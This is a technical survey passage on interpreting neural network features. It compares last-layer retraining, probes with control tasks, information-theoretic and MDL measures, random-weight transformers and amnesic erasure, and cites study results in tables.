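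All these shuffling tests concern the networks' outputs. If shuffling the cars and trucks leaves the outputs unchanged, the network did not rely on the vehicles, but a new head might still be able to tell a car from a truck.

### The reply from Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues tested that on images of the same kind, known as Dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten zero or one, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a handwritten seven or nine (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or truck (MNIST-CIFAR). They trained 20-layer ResNets from random weights on training sets in which the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of images, then fitted new heads to balanced held-out images.

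When the halves always agreed in training, the original networks scored 0% in their worst group on all three datasets. This fits Shah and colleagues' result, since a network that relies only on the digit is wrong whenever the halves disagree. But on MNIST-MNIST, a new head scored 99% in its worst group.

A network can score high without having learned the core feature from these images, because features learned from one kind of picture often work for another. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a second set of networks on the digits in the top half alone and gave them new heads for the bottom half. The table compares worst-group accuracy for the two sets of networks after head replacement. The researchers describe the last two results in the right-hand column only as comparable to the baseline.

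| Core feature | Backbone trained on top-half digits alone | Backbone trained on full images, halves always agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | Comparable |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | Comparable |

A new head can still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy, but features for telling zeros from ones did about as well, so this is not evidence that training on the full images taught the network anything about clothes. For cars and trucks, a new head scored about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so it recovered little of the core feature.

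But when the halves disagreed in just 1% of training images, new heads beat the baseline on all three datasets and came close to networks trained and tested on bottom halves alone. Kirichenko and colleagues see no contradiction between their findings and those of Shah and colleagues, who had tested only perfect correlation and only the original outputs.

Kirichenko and colleagues show the transition in more detail in a related experiment. They sorted handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class a usual colour and trained a small network from random weights. When class and colour were uncorrelated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

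| Share of training digits in their class's usual colour | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

With correlations up to 95%, the new head recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, which fits the view that the features are sound. At 99.5%, it falls about 14 points short of the network trained without the correlation, so part of the failure probably lies in the features. Alain and Bengio found that random layers can also make digits easier to classify, so even the 77.3% in the last row may not reflect anything the network learned about digits in training.

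### Noise as the deciding factor

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) offers a theory of when training produces good core features, based on two kinds of noise. Core noise is how far the core feature fails to determine the label, for example because some labels are wrong. Spurious noise is how far the spurious feature fails to follow the label, as when a waterbird appears on land.

In their model, the core features x₁ and the label y are related by

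y = x₁β + ε_core

The spurious features are x₂ = yγ + ε_spu in training and x₂ = ε_spu in testing, where the correlation with y disappears. β and γ are unit vectors, and the two noise terms have variances η²_core and η²_spu. The network is linear, f(x) = xWb, where W is the feature extractor and b is the head.

The lowest training error comes from mixing the two sources:

αx₁β + (1 − α)x₂γ, where α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

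This is the usual way to combine two noisy measurements, with less weight on the noisier one. Now suppose the network has only one feature, equal to this mixture. In testing, x₂ is pure noise, and a new head can only rescale the mixture. To restore the core part to full strength, the head must divide by α, which leaves the noise multiplied by (1 − α)/α = η²_core/η²_spu. The expected error is then (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the lowest possible error.

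If η_core is half of η_spu, the error is only 1.25 times the minimum. If η_core is twice η_spu, full rescaling would give five times the minimum, and the best head has to balance a weak core signal against amplified noise. Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor bounds the eventual error of networks with more features when core noise is smaller than spurious noise. When core noise is much larger, they prove that the error after retraining the head stays far above the minimum. The proofs assume a linear network, unlimited data and an extremely small learning rate, so they are at best a guide to real networks.

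To test the theory, Ye and colleagues added core noise to real datasets by flipping labels. They fitted new heads to ImageNet-pretrained backbones before and after ordinary training on the target data, so the difference in accuracy measures how that training affected the features. On Dominoes images with vehicles as the core feature, training improved the new head's accuracy by up to 6.7 points when core noise was lower than spurious noise. It reduced accuracy by 12 points when core noise exceeded spurious noise the most.

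On Waterbirds, where spurious noise is 5%, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no core noise and reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% core noise. Training was already harmful at 6% core noise, close to the threshold the theory predicts. The theory therefore predicts that ordinary training will produce good core features on standard Waterbirds, which has no core noise. The CelebA results fit the theory less well, since training still helped by half a point with 6% spurious noise and 10% core noise.

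Their method, which gives the paper its name, protects some features from this process. It compresses the pretrained features without labels, freezes the result, and trains only the remaining features. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, new heads reached 92.4% worst-group accuracy on backbones trained this way and 87.6% on ordinarily trained ones. Heads that used only the compressed pretrained features reached 93.1%. The pretrained backbone had encoded the core feature well, and ordinary training on noisy labels made it harder to recover.

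### Neurons that mix core and spurious features

The theory's difficult case is a single feature that mixes what a classifier needs with what it should ignore. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such mixtures in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their training data, 46% of benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and no malignant image does. To obtain the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then applied DFR, with these accuracies:

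| Test images | Original network | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR greatly improved accuracy on malignant images but lowered it on benign ones. The figures do not clearly show that it corrected a reliance on patches. Pasting a patch onto malignant images did not make the original network miss more of them, so its low accuracy on them may have more to do with their scarcity in the training set, where they made up about 12% of images. After DFR, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on images without them in both classes. One possible reason is that all the patches on malignant images were pasted and all those on benign images were real, so the new head could have learned to tell the two kinds apart.

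Individual neurons, the entries of h(x), provide the more direct evidence. DFR's ℓ1 penalty set 96% of the head's weights to zero on this dataset, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues mapped where in an image each neuron responds, and found that some of the discarded neurons responded to patches or image borders, while some of those with large weights responded only to the lesion. DFR also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present.

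A head has a single weight for each neuron and output, so it cannot keep a neuron's response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch. At best, it can use other neurons to cancel the unwanted part. Darbinyan and colleagues found similar mixing in pretrained features on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues note that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not carry over to other datasets. They also leave open whether the features are at fault or logistic regression just selects poorly among them.

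### Features that fade before the last layer

A network might also encode a core feature in its middle layers and discard it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting a head to features from all layers at once. They used a penalty that drives the weights of less useful features towards zero, kept the highest-scoring features and fitted a fresh head to them on balanced data. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs:

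| Dataset | Last layer only (DFR) | Selected features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

Hameed and colleagues take the gains on the first two datasets as a sign that the last layer had lost useful features, but the evidence is thin. The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the spread between runs of ordinary DFR, and on CelebA the new method only matches the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for the last layer alone. Most of the selected features also came from the later layers. Hermann and Lampinen found clearer evidence of such loss in AlexNet, where features became less decodable from one fully connected layer to the next. But this also happened in untrained networks, so some of the loss comes from the architecture rather than training.

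### Why a failed recovery is weak evidence of absence

A new head may do badly because the information is missing or because the head is too simple to extract it. If two neurons carry two bits perfectly, a linear classifier can get their XOR right for at most three of the four combinations, while a small nonlinear decoder can get all four right. Hermann and Lampinen's check with nonlinear decoders therefore strengthens their case considerably, but it only shows that decoders of about that size can't extract the information. Larger decoders might compute the property themselves, which researchers try to detect with control tasks.

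The data used to fit the head may also be too few or of the wrong kind. Le and colleagues had only 240 balanced images to fit a head on 2,048 features. In a more extreme case, *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise and fitted new heads to frozen audio networks, using one or five examples per class. Accuracy dropped when the test clips had different backgrounds from those examples, even with large pretrained networks. They conclude that limited network capacity cannot explain the failure. The failure also does not show that the features lack the foreground sound, because a head cannot learn from one clip of a cough over a vacuum cleaner which of the two sounds defines the class.

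Sometimes nobody has tried a new head. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs. On the hardest examples, whose labels depend on combinations of up to four factors, accuracy stayed near 50% under all 20 optimiser settings they tried. When they froze the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs during training, accuracy rose to about 70%. Masking those inputs after ordinary training brought no such improvement. Ordinary training may still have produced the needed features, because masking leaves the old head in place and, as Zhang and Liu point out, a different readout might recover the information.

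Comparing a decoder's scores across networks is more informative than looking at one low score. If the same decoder, fitted to the same data, does worse on a trained network than on an untrained or merely pretrained one, the decoder's weakness is a less likely explanation. Hermann and Lampinen's results on redundant features and Ye and colleagues' results on noisy labels both show this drop, so they are the strongest evidence that training can damage features. Even then, the comparison shows only that the property became harder to extract from that layer with that decoder.

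This narrower finding can be enough to explain the original network's errors, because the original head was also linear and received only the last layer's features. If a well-fitted linear classifier with plenty of data cannot decode a property from those features, the original head could not have done so either, even if the property could be decoded with a nonlinear decoder or from an earlier layer.

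## The view that a new head shows what can be learned, not what was known

A new head starts with no information about its task and learns from labelled examples, so its score depends on the type of head, the number of examples and what it learns from their labels, as well as on the features. On this view, a high score shows only that a head can learn the task from these features, not that the original network had already learned it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asks how to tell whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has simply learned the task. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

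### Information that is present but out of reach

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a label T, such as a word's part of speech, and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, its average uncertainty in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows R. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but every probe gives an upper bound on it, because a probe's average loss on unseen data equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative penalty for the probe's own errors. A better probe therefore gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. In their terms, a probe learning the task is no different from the representation encoding it.

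They then show that mutual information is a poor way to judge a network. BERT turns a sentence into a series of vectors. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is almost certain with real-valued vectors, a perfect decoder could recover the sentence from them. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The argument doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors. By this measure, both networks' features contain any information that someone could work out from the input.

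In practice, probes fall well short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues fitted deep probes to a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared its features with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. In theory, BERT's features can't hold less information, because a decoder could identify the word from them and look up its fastText vector. In English, the part-of-speech labels had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.39 remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But in Turkish, 0.23 bits remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited training data, and they urge researchers to define what it means for a property to be easy to extract.

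They mention one possible attempt at such a definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. The message contains all the information in the original text, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of permitted decoders, which they call a predictive family:

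H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average loss, E[−log f(y | x)], of any decoder f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means the decoder receives no input, so it can only learn how common each label is. I_V, the usable information, is how much X reduces the best achievable loss. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear heads, I_V measures what a new head could extract with unlimited data.

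Suppose the features are two independent fair bits and the label is their XOR. The two features determine the label, so the mutual information is one bit, but the usable information for linear heads is zero. A linear boundary can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but its loss on the fourth outweighs its gains on the others, so the best linear head predicts 50% every time. If a further layer computes the XOR and stores it as a feature, the usable information rises to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information but not mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same contrast for labels that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form.

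With linear heads as the family, usable information gives "decodable" a precise meaning. It also answers part of the objection, because training a head is a search for a good linear map, and whether one exists depends on the features, not on the examples used to find it. But a good map may exist even for untrained features, and its existence doesn't mean that the original network ever learned it.

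### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

The definition of usable information assumes unlimited data, but a researcher has to estimate it from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many examples halve it. Their bound on this error also grows with the flexibility of the family, and linear heads are very flexible when there are many features.

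Take the 532 balanced Waterbirds images again, with their 2,048 features, and replace the bird labels with coin flips, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A head reproduces these labels exactly if its weights w satisfy

w · h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 532

This is a system of 532 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that no feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for each of the 2⁵³² possible labellings, a number with 161 digits. Each labelling has infinitely many solutions, because 1,516 dimensions of w remain free. Even with 4,098 images, twice the number of weights including the constant, a linear head could separate the classes perfectly for half of all labellings.

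The features would seem to hold a full bit of usable information about each coin flip if judged by the 532 training images, but they hold none. The same head would be right about half the time on new images.

### Random labels as a yardstick

Good accuracy on unseen examples shows that a head has not merely memorised its training examples. But most words in an unseen sentence also appear in the training data, so a head can do well at part-of-speech tagging by memorising each word's usual tag, without using context.

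Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with a control task. They draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and keep it the same in every sentence. Grammar is then no help, so a head can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers above a layer of plain word vectors. The results below, in per cent and percentage points, are for heads on the first recurrent layer:

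| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three heads do equally well on the real tags. The large nonlinear head does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence of what the features encode. Linear heads memorise less, but still enough to reach 71.2% on random tags.

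Selectivity also distinguished a trained layer from an untrained one when accuracy barely did. Linear heads scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer above the same word vectors, but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that heads on the trained layer depend less on word identity and more on something the layer learned.

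Critics doubt that random labels isolate the head's contribution. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to prefer heads that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper had shown the opposite. Features that make words easy to identify also make random tags easier to learn, so low selectivity shows only that a head could have memorised the task.

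Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are hard to extend to whole sentences. The remedy is to identify a shortcut that the head might use, then randomise the labels while preserving that shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 on the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

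### Counting how much the labels contribute

A control task compares final scores, while *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a score. Suppose Alice has the features and labels, Bob has only the features, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 0.15 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 50%. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the total must include the bits needed to give it to him.

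In the online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels at a flat rate of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything she has sent so far and continue in this way to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their features)

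where p_θᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, and each later step roughly doubles the number of labels that Bob has. If a pattern is easy to see in the features, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the rest cost little. If the probe has to learn mostly from the labels, Alice sends many expensive ones first.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, with a probe that had two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

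| Features | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's plain word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo's first recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

On the plain word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needs a much longer code for the random tags. Accuracy was higher on random tags in eight of the ten probe designs tested with these vectors, but the code for random tags was never shorter.

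Their second version sends the probe's weights explicitly. It describes the fitted weights by a probability distribution β and charges for its divergence from a distribution α that both sides agreed on in advance:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

For the first recurrent layer, this gave 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the random ones. The two versions agree closely, although one favors probes that learn from few labels and the other favors small probes. Code length also depends on the type of probe and the dataset, so it is informative only when compared with another from the same setup.

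### Transformers with random middle layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a network can do with most of its weights untrained. They gave small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, random weights and froze the middle layers. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each input token and its position into a vector, and the unembedding at the output end. In the modular addition task, they trained about 204,000 weights and left 25 million frozen.

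The models had two layers and a width of 1,024, and they faced four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that belongs to a repeated marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether up to 60 parentheses are properly balanced.

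The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs:

| Task | Unembedding only | Embeddings only | Both ends | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 17.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The random transformers solved all four tasks once both ends were trained. On decimal addition they easily beat a fully trained LSTM, an older recurrent design, which scored 53.0%. Some of their attention patterns also resembled those of fully trained transformers. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers can already perform these computations, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. Because nobody had trained the middle layers, even a perfect score after fitting both ends is no evidence that earlier training gave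 a network the ability.

Last-layer retraining corresponds to the "unembedding only" column, where the results are much worse. In modular addition, the new unembedding fitted 47.9% of the training pairs but got only 0.4% of the test pairs right, slightly below the 0.5% expected from guessing. It scored 92.3% on parentheses, but most of the sequences are unbalanced, so a constant guess would often be right. Training the embeddings is a far stronger intervention because it changes the input to the frozen layers, and therefore the features themselves, whereas a new head can only use fixed features. The random-transformer results therefore don't show that a new linear head can extract algorithms from any random network.

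The method has limits even when both the input embeddings and the output head are trained. Random transformers of width 16 solved none of the four tasks reliably. When Zhong and Andreas asked models of width 128 to memorise 262,144 arbitrary associations, a fully trained model learned 80.5% of them and a random one learned 4.5%. A random transformer of width 512 trained on simple children's stories wrote largely grammatical nonsense, and its prediction loss was about the same as that of a fully trained model of width 32. They explain these results by "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings steer the hidden states into a few dimensions where the random layers happen to compute something useful. When they trained random transformers to imitate other networks, the error rose sharply as those networks' hidden states grew from 12 to 32 dimensions.

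Frozen-model experiments sometimes train the input side too. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, froze small language models and trained a linear head to find who did what in a sentence. They also trained the token embeddings, because the input format used a separator token in a role that was new to the models. As a control, they trained the same parts in models with random middle layers. In the largest size, the random model scored 26.1, the frozen pretrained model 44.7 and a fully fine-tuned model 65.8, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 19 points of the frozen model's score, and the other 26 can be reached by training the same parts around random layers. In a stricter test, where the only embedding they trained was the separator's, the pretrained layers still made a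 statistically significant contribution in the two larger of the four model sizes.

### Controls that separate reading out from learning

The best reply to the objection is that researchers can measure how much the new head learns for itself. The main controls refit the same kind of head after changing one part of the experiment:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
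| Unseen examples | The head memorised individual examples | It may have memorised parts that recur, such as words, or learned the task from the labels |
| Labels shuffled across all examples | Test examples leaked into the training data | It may still have memorised recurring parts, since no head can beat chance on such labels |
| One random label per word | The head is too weak or too strong a memoriser for anyone to notice | A head that could have memorised the task may not have done so |
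| A random vector per word in place of the features | Knowing which word it is would be enough | The gain over word identity may come from the architecture, not from training |
| An untrained copy of the network | The architecture alone explains the score | Training may have encoded the property without using it |
| Scores at several sample sizes | The head needed many labels to learn the task | No fixed number of labels divides reading out from learning |

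The two kinds of random label are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but describes a control task only as one with random labels. If every example gets its own random label, any head scores at chance on unseen examples, and selectivity only measures how far accuracy on the real task is above chance. Hewitt and Liang's control task is informative because each word keeps its random label in new sentences.

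The random-vector control is a stricter baseline than chance. In Pimentel and colleagues' English experiment, a probe that started with a random vector for each word and could adjust it during training left 0.64 of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech. Word identity alone therefore removed more than four-fifths of the uncertainty, so the 0.23 bits left with BERT should be compared with 0.64.

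An untrained network is often a surprisingly strong baseline. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with random ones but kept its trained word vectors. On the task of labelling grammatical relations between words, a probe scored 94.0% on the trained first layer and 90.3% on the random one. The online code lengths were further apart, at 74 thousand bits for the trained layer and 106 thousand for the random one. Because both versions used the trained word vectors, the gap measures only what training added in the layers above them. For Waterbirds, the backbone trained only on ImageNet serves as a similar baseline, though it is far from untrained.

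Training probes on less data can reveal differences between representations that a full dataset hides. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study in which Zhang and Bowman found that untrained recurrent layers supported almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as trained ones. When they gave the probes less training data, the trained layers supported clearly higher accuracy. With plenty of labels, a head can learn enough itself to make up for poor features. The Waterbirds result holds up well by this standard, because a few hundred balanced images were enough to train a new head but far too few to train a whole network.

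None of the controls in the table can establish why the original network encoded a property. Belinkov describes a control that comes closer, from his 2021 study with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting features. A property can therefore be decodable from a trained network even when its training task did not reward encoding it.

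## The view that reliance must be tested in the original model

Researchers who hold this view accept that a new head can reveal what the features encode, but they object to inferring from this what the network used. If h(x) is the representation of an input x and c is the original head, the network's output is c(h(x)). Retraining replaces c with a new head, c′, so every score measured afterwards belongs to a second network, c′(h(x)). Whether the first network relied on a property depends on what c(h(x)) would have been if the property had been different or missing, and c′ does not affect that output.

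In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turn this argument into a test. If a model uses a property for a task, removing the property from its representations should make it worse at the task. If removal makes little difference, they argue, the property contributes little to how the model does the task, though this second inference has held up less well than the first.

### Three interventions compared

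Replacing the head is one of three interventions relevant to these questions. The other two keep the original head. One changes the features with an eraser g, and the other changes the input from x to an edited version x̃.

| What changes | Output measured | What stays fixed | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | c′(h(x)) | Input and feature extractor | What a new classifier can do with the features |
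| The features | c(g(h(x))) | Input, feature extractor and head | Whether the original outputs depend on what g removed |
| The input | c(h(x̃)) | The whole network | Whether the outputs depend on the property at any stage |

In the loan office described earlier, replacing the head means hiring a new manager, who could learn to sort the summary sheets by month of birth. This would not show whether the old manager used the month. Erasure means covering the month on every sheet before the old manager sees it, and an input edit means changing the month on the application form. Neither would change a decision, so the office does not rely on the month.

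These two tests give different results for rent. Changing the rent on the form changes some decisions, but there is no rent to cover on the sheet because the clerks have already subtracted it from income. Erasure tests reliance only on what the representation still encodes at the layer where the researcher intervenes.

Editing the input looks like the most direct test, and the earlier test on birds without backgrounds did this. It requires changing one property while leaving everything else alone, which is feasible for the background of a photograph but often impossible for a word's part of speech. Unusual edits can also cause errors of their own. Erasure needs only labelled examples of the property, but the researcher then has to find where the features encode it.

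### Properties that the task does not need

Much of the doubt about probes comes from the control study that Belinkov describes, in which probes could decode a linguistic property that never varied in the networks' training data. In that study, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on the sentence-inference task MultiNLI. For one control dataset, they kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. For two others, they kept only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI.

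They then probed all the networks on separate sentences in which the property did vary. These are the probes' accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence, on tasks where guessing scores 50%:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

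The pretrained word vectors that the networks started from explain much of this. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, the probes' accuracy barely depended on whether the property had varied in training. For tense, it was 63.8% when the property had varied and 63.1% when it had not.

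Ravichander and colleagues found the same result in an artificial task without real language. The networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer hidden units.

There are two reasons for caution. The rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the probing task's own tense labels only 89% of the time, so tense may not have been perfectly constant. More importantly, a network can rely on something that its task does not require. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might well give different answers when someone changes the tense. The experiment did not test this, and only an intervention can show whether a network's answers depend on a property.

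### Removing a property one direction at a time

Elazar and colleagues used an eraser called iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). For a property with two values, it works like this:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weights θ that predicts the property from the features h.
2. Remove the component of every feature vector that lies along θ, by computing h − θ(θ · h)/‖θ‖².
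3. Fit a new classifier to the edited features, and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Stop when the latest classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Suppose h is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 1). Then θ · h is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so step 2 subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The first classifier now gives this and every other edited vector a score of zero before its constant, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. One pass is seldom enough, because several directions may each encode part of the property. The final eraser is the product of all the projections, P = Pₖ … P₂P₁, and it needs no labels for new inputs.

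The geometry also shows why a property can be decodable even when the original head doesn't rely on it. If an eraser removes the component of a representation h along a unit vector u, a score w · h in the original head, with weights w, changes by −(w · u)(u · h). This change is zero if w is perpendicular to u, even if a probe can decode the property perfectly along u.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues erased linguistic properties from the hidden states that enter BERT's output head, left the head unchanged, and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Since removing any direction may lower accuracy, they also tested removing an equal number of random directions. They treat an effect as evidence that BERT uses a property only if it is larger than the effect of removing random directions.

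BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, and before any removal its word accuracy was 94%. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. The properties are each word's grammatical relation to another word, its part of speech in a fine and a coarse scheme, whether it belongs to a name, and whether it starts or ends a phrase:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
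|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A probe could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, and erasing them caused the largest drop in performance.

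Six properties are too few to establish that there is no correlation, and some rows are stronger evidence than others. Erasing grammatical relations removed all but 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was nearly as destructive, so most of that 87-point drop is weak evidence about grammar. The evidence for parts of speech is much better, since erasing the coarse scheme caused a 32-point drop, compared with about 4 points for random directions.

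A second control checks whether the eraser removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra features and trained its final layer to use them. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the eraser must have removed other useful information along with the grammatical relations. However, this control trains part of the head, so it also tests a modified network. Adding the labels without erasing anything also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

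They then hid each word from BERT, as in its training. Word accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% when they erased coarse parts of speech, but only to 54.6% when they erased random directions. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This makes sense because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

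The null result for phrase boundaries also holds only for the last layer. When words were hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced word accuracy. Earlier layers may use a property and pass on only the result.

### Grammatical number, where encoding and use line up

Nobody knows in advance whether BERT needs phrase boundaries to predict words, so there is no known answer to check the method against. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by choosing a task that requires the property they study, grammatical number. They hide the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and check whether BERT gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT does this well, so it must use information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

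With nullspace projection, they erased number from one layer at a time, either at the position of the subject noun or at that of the hidden verb. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the task, in percentage points:

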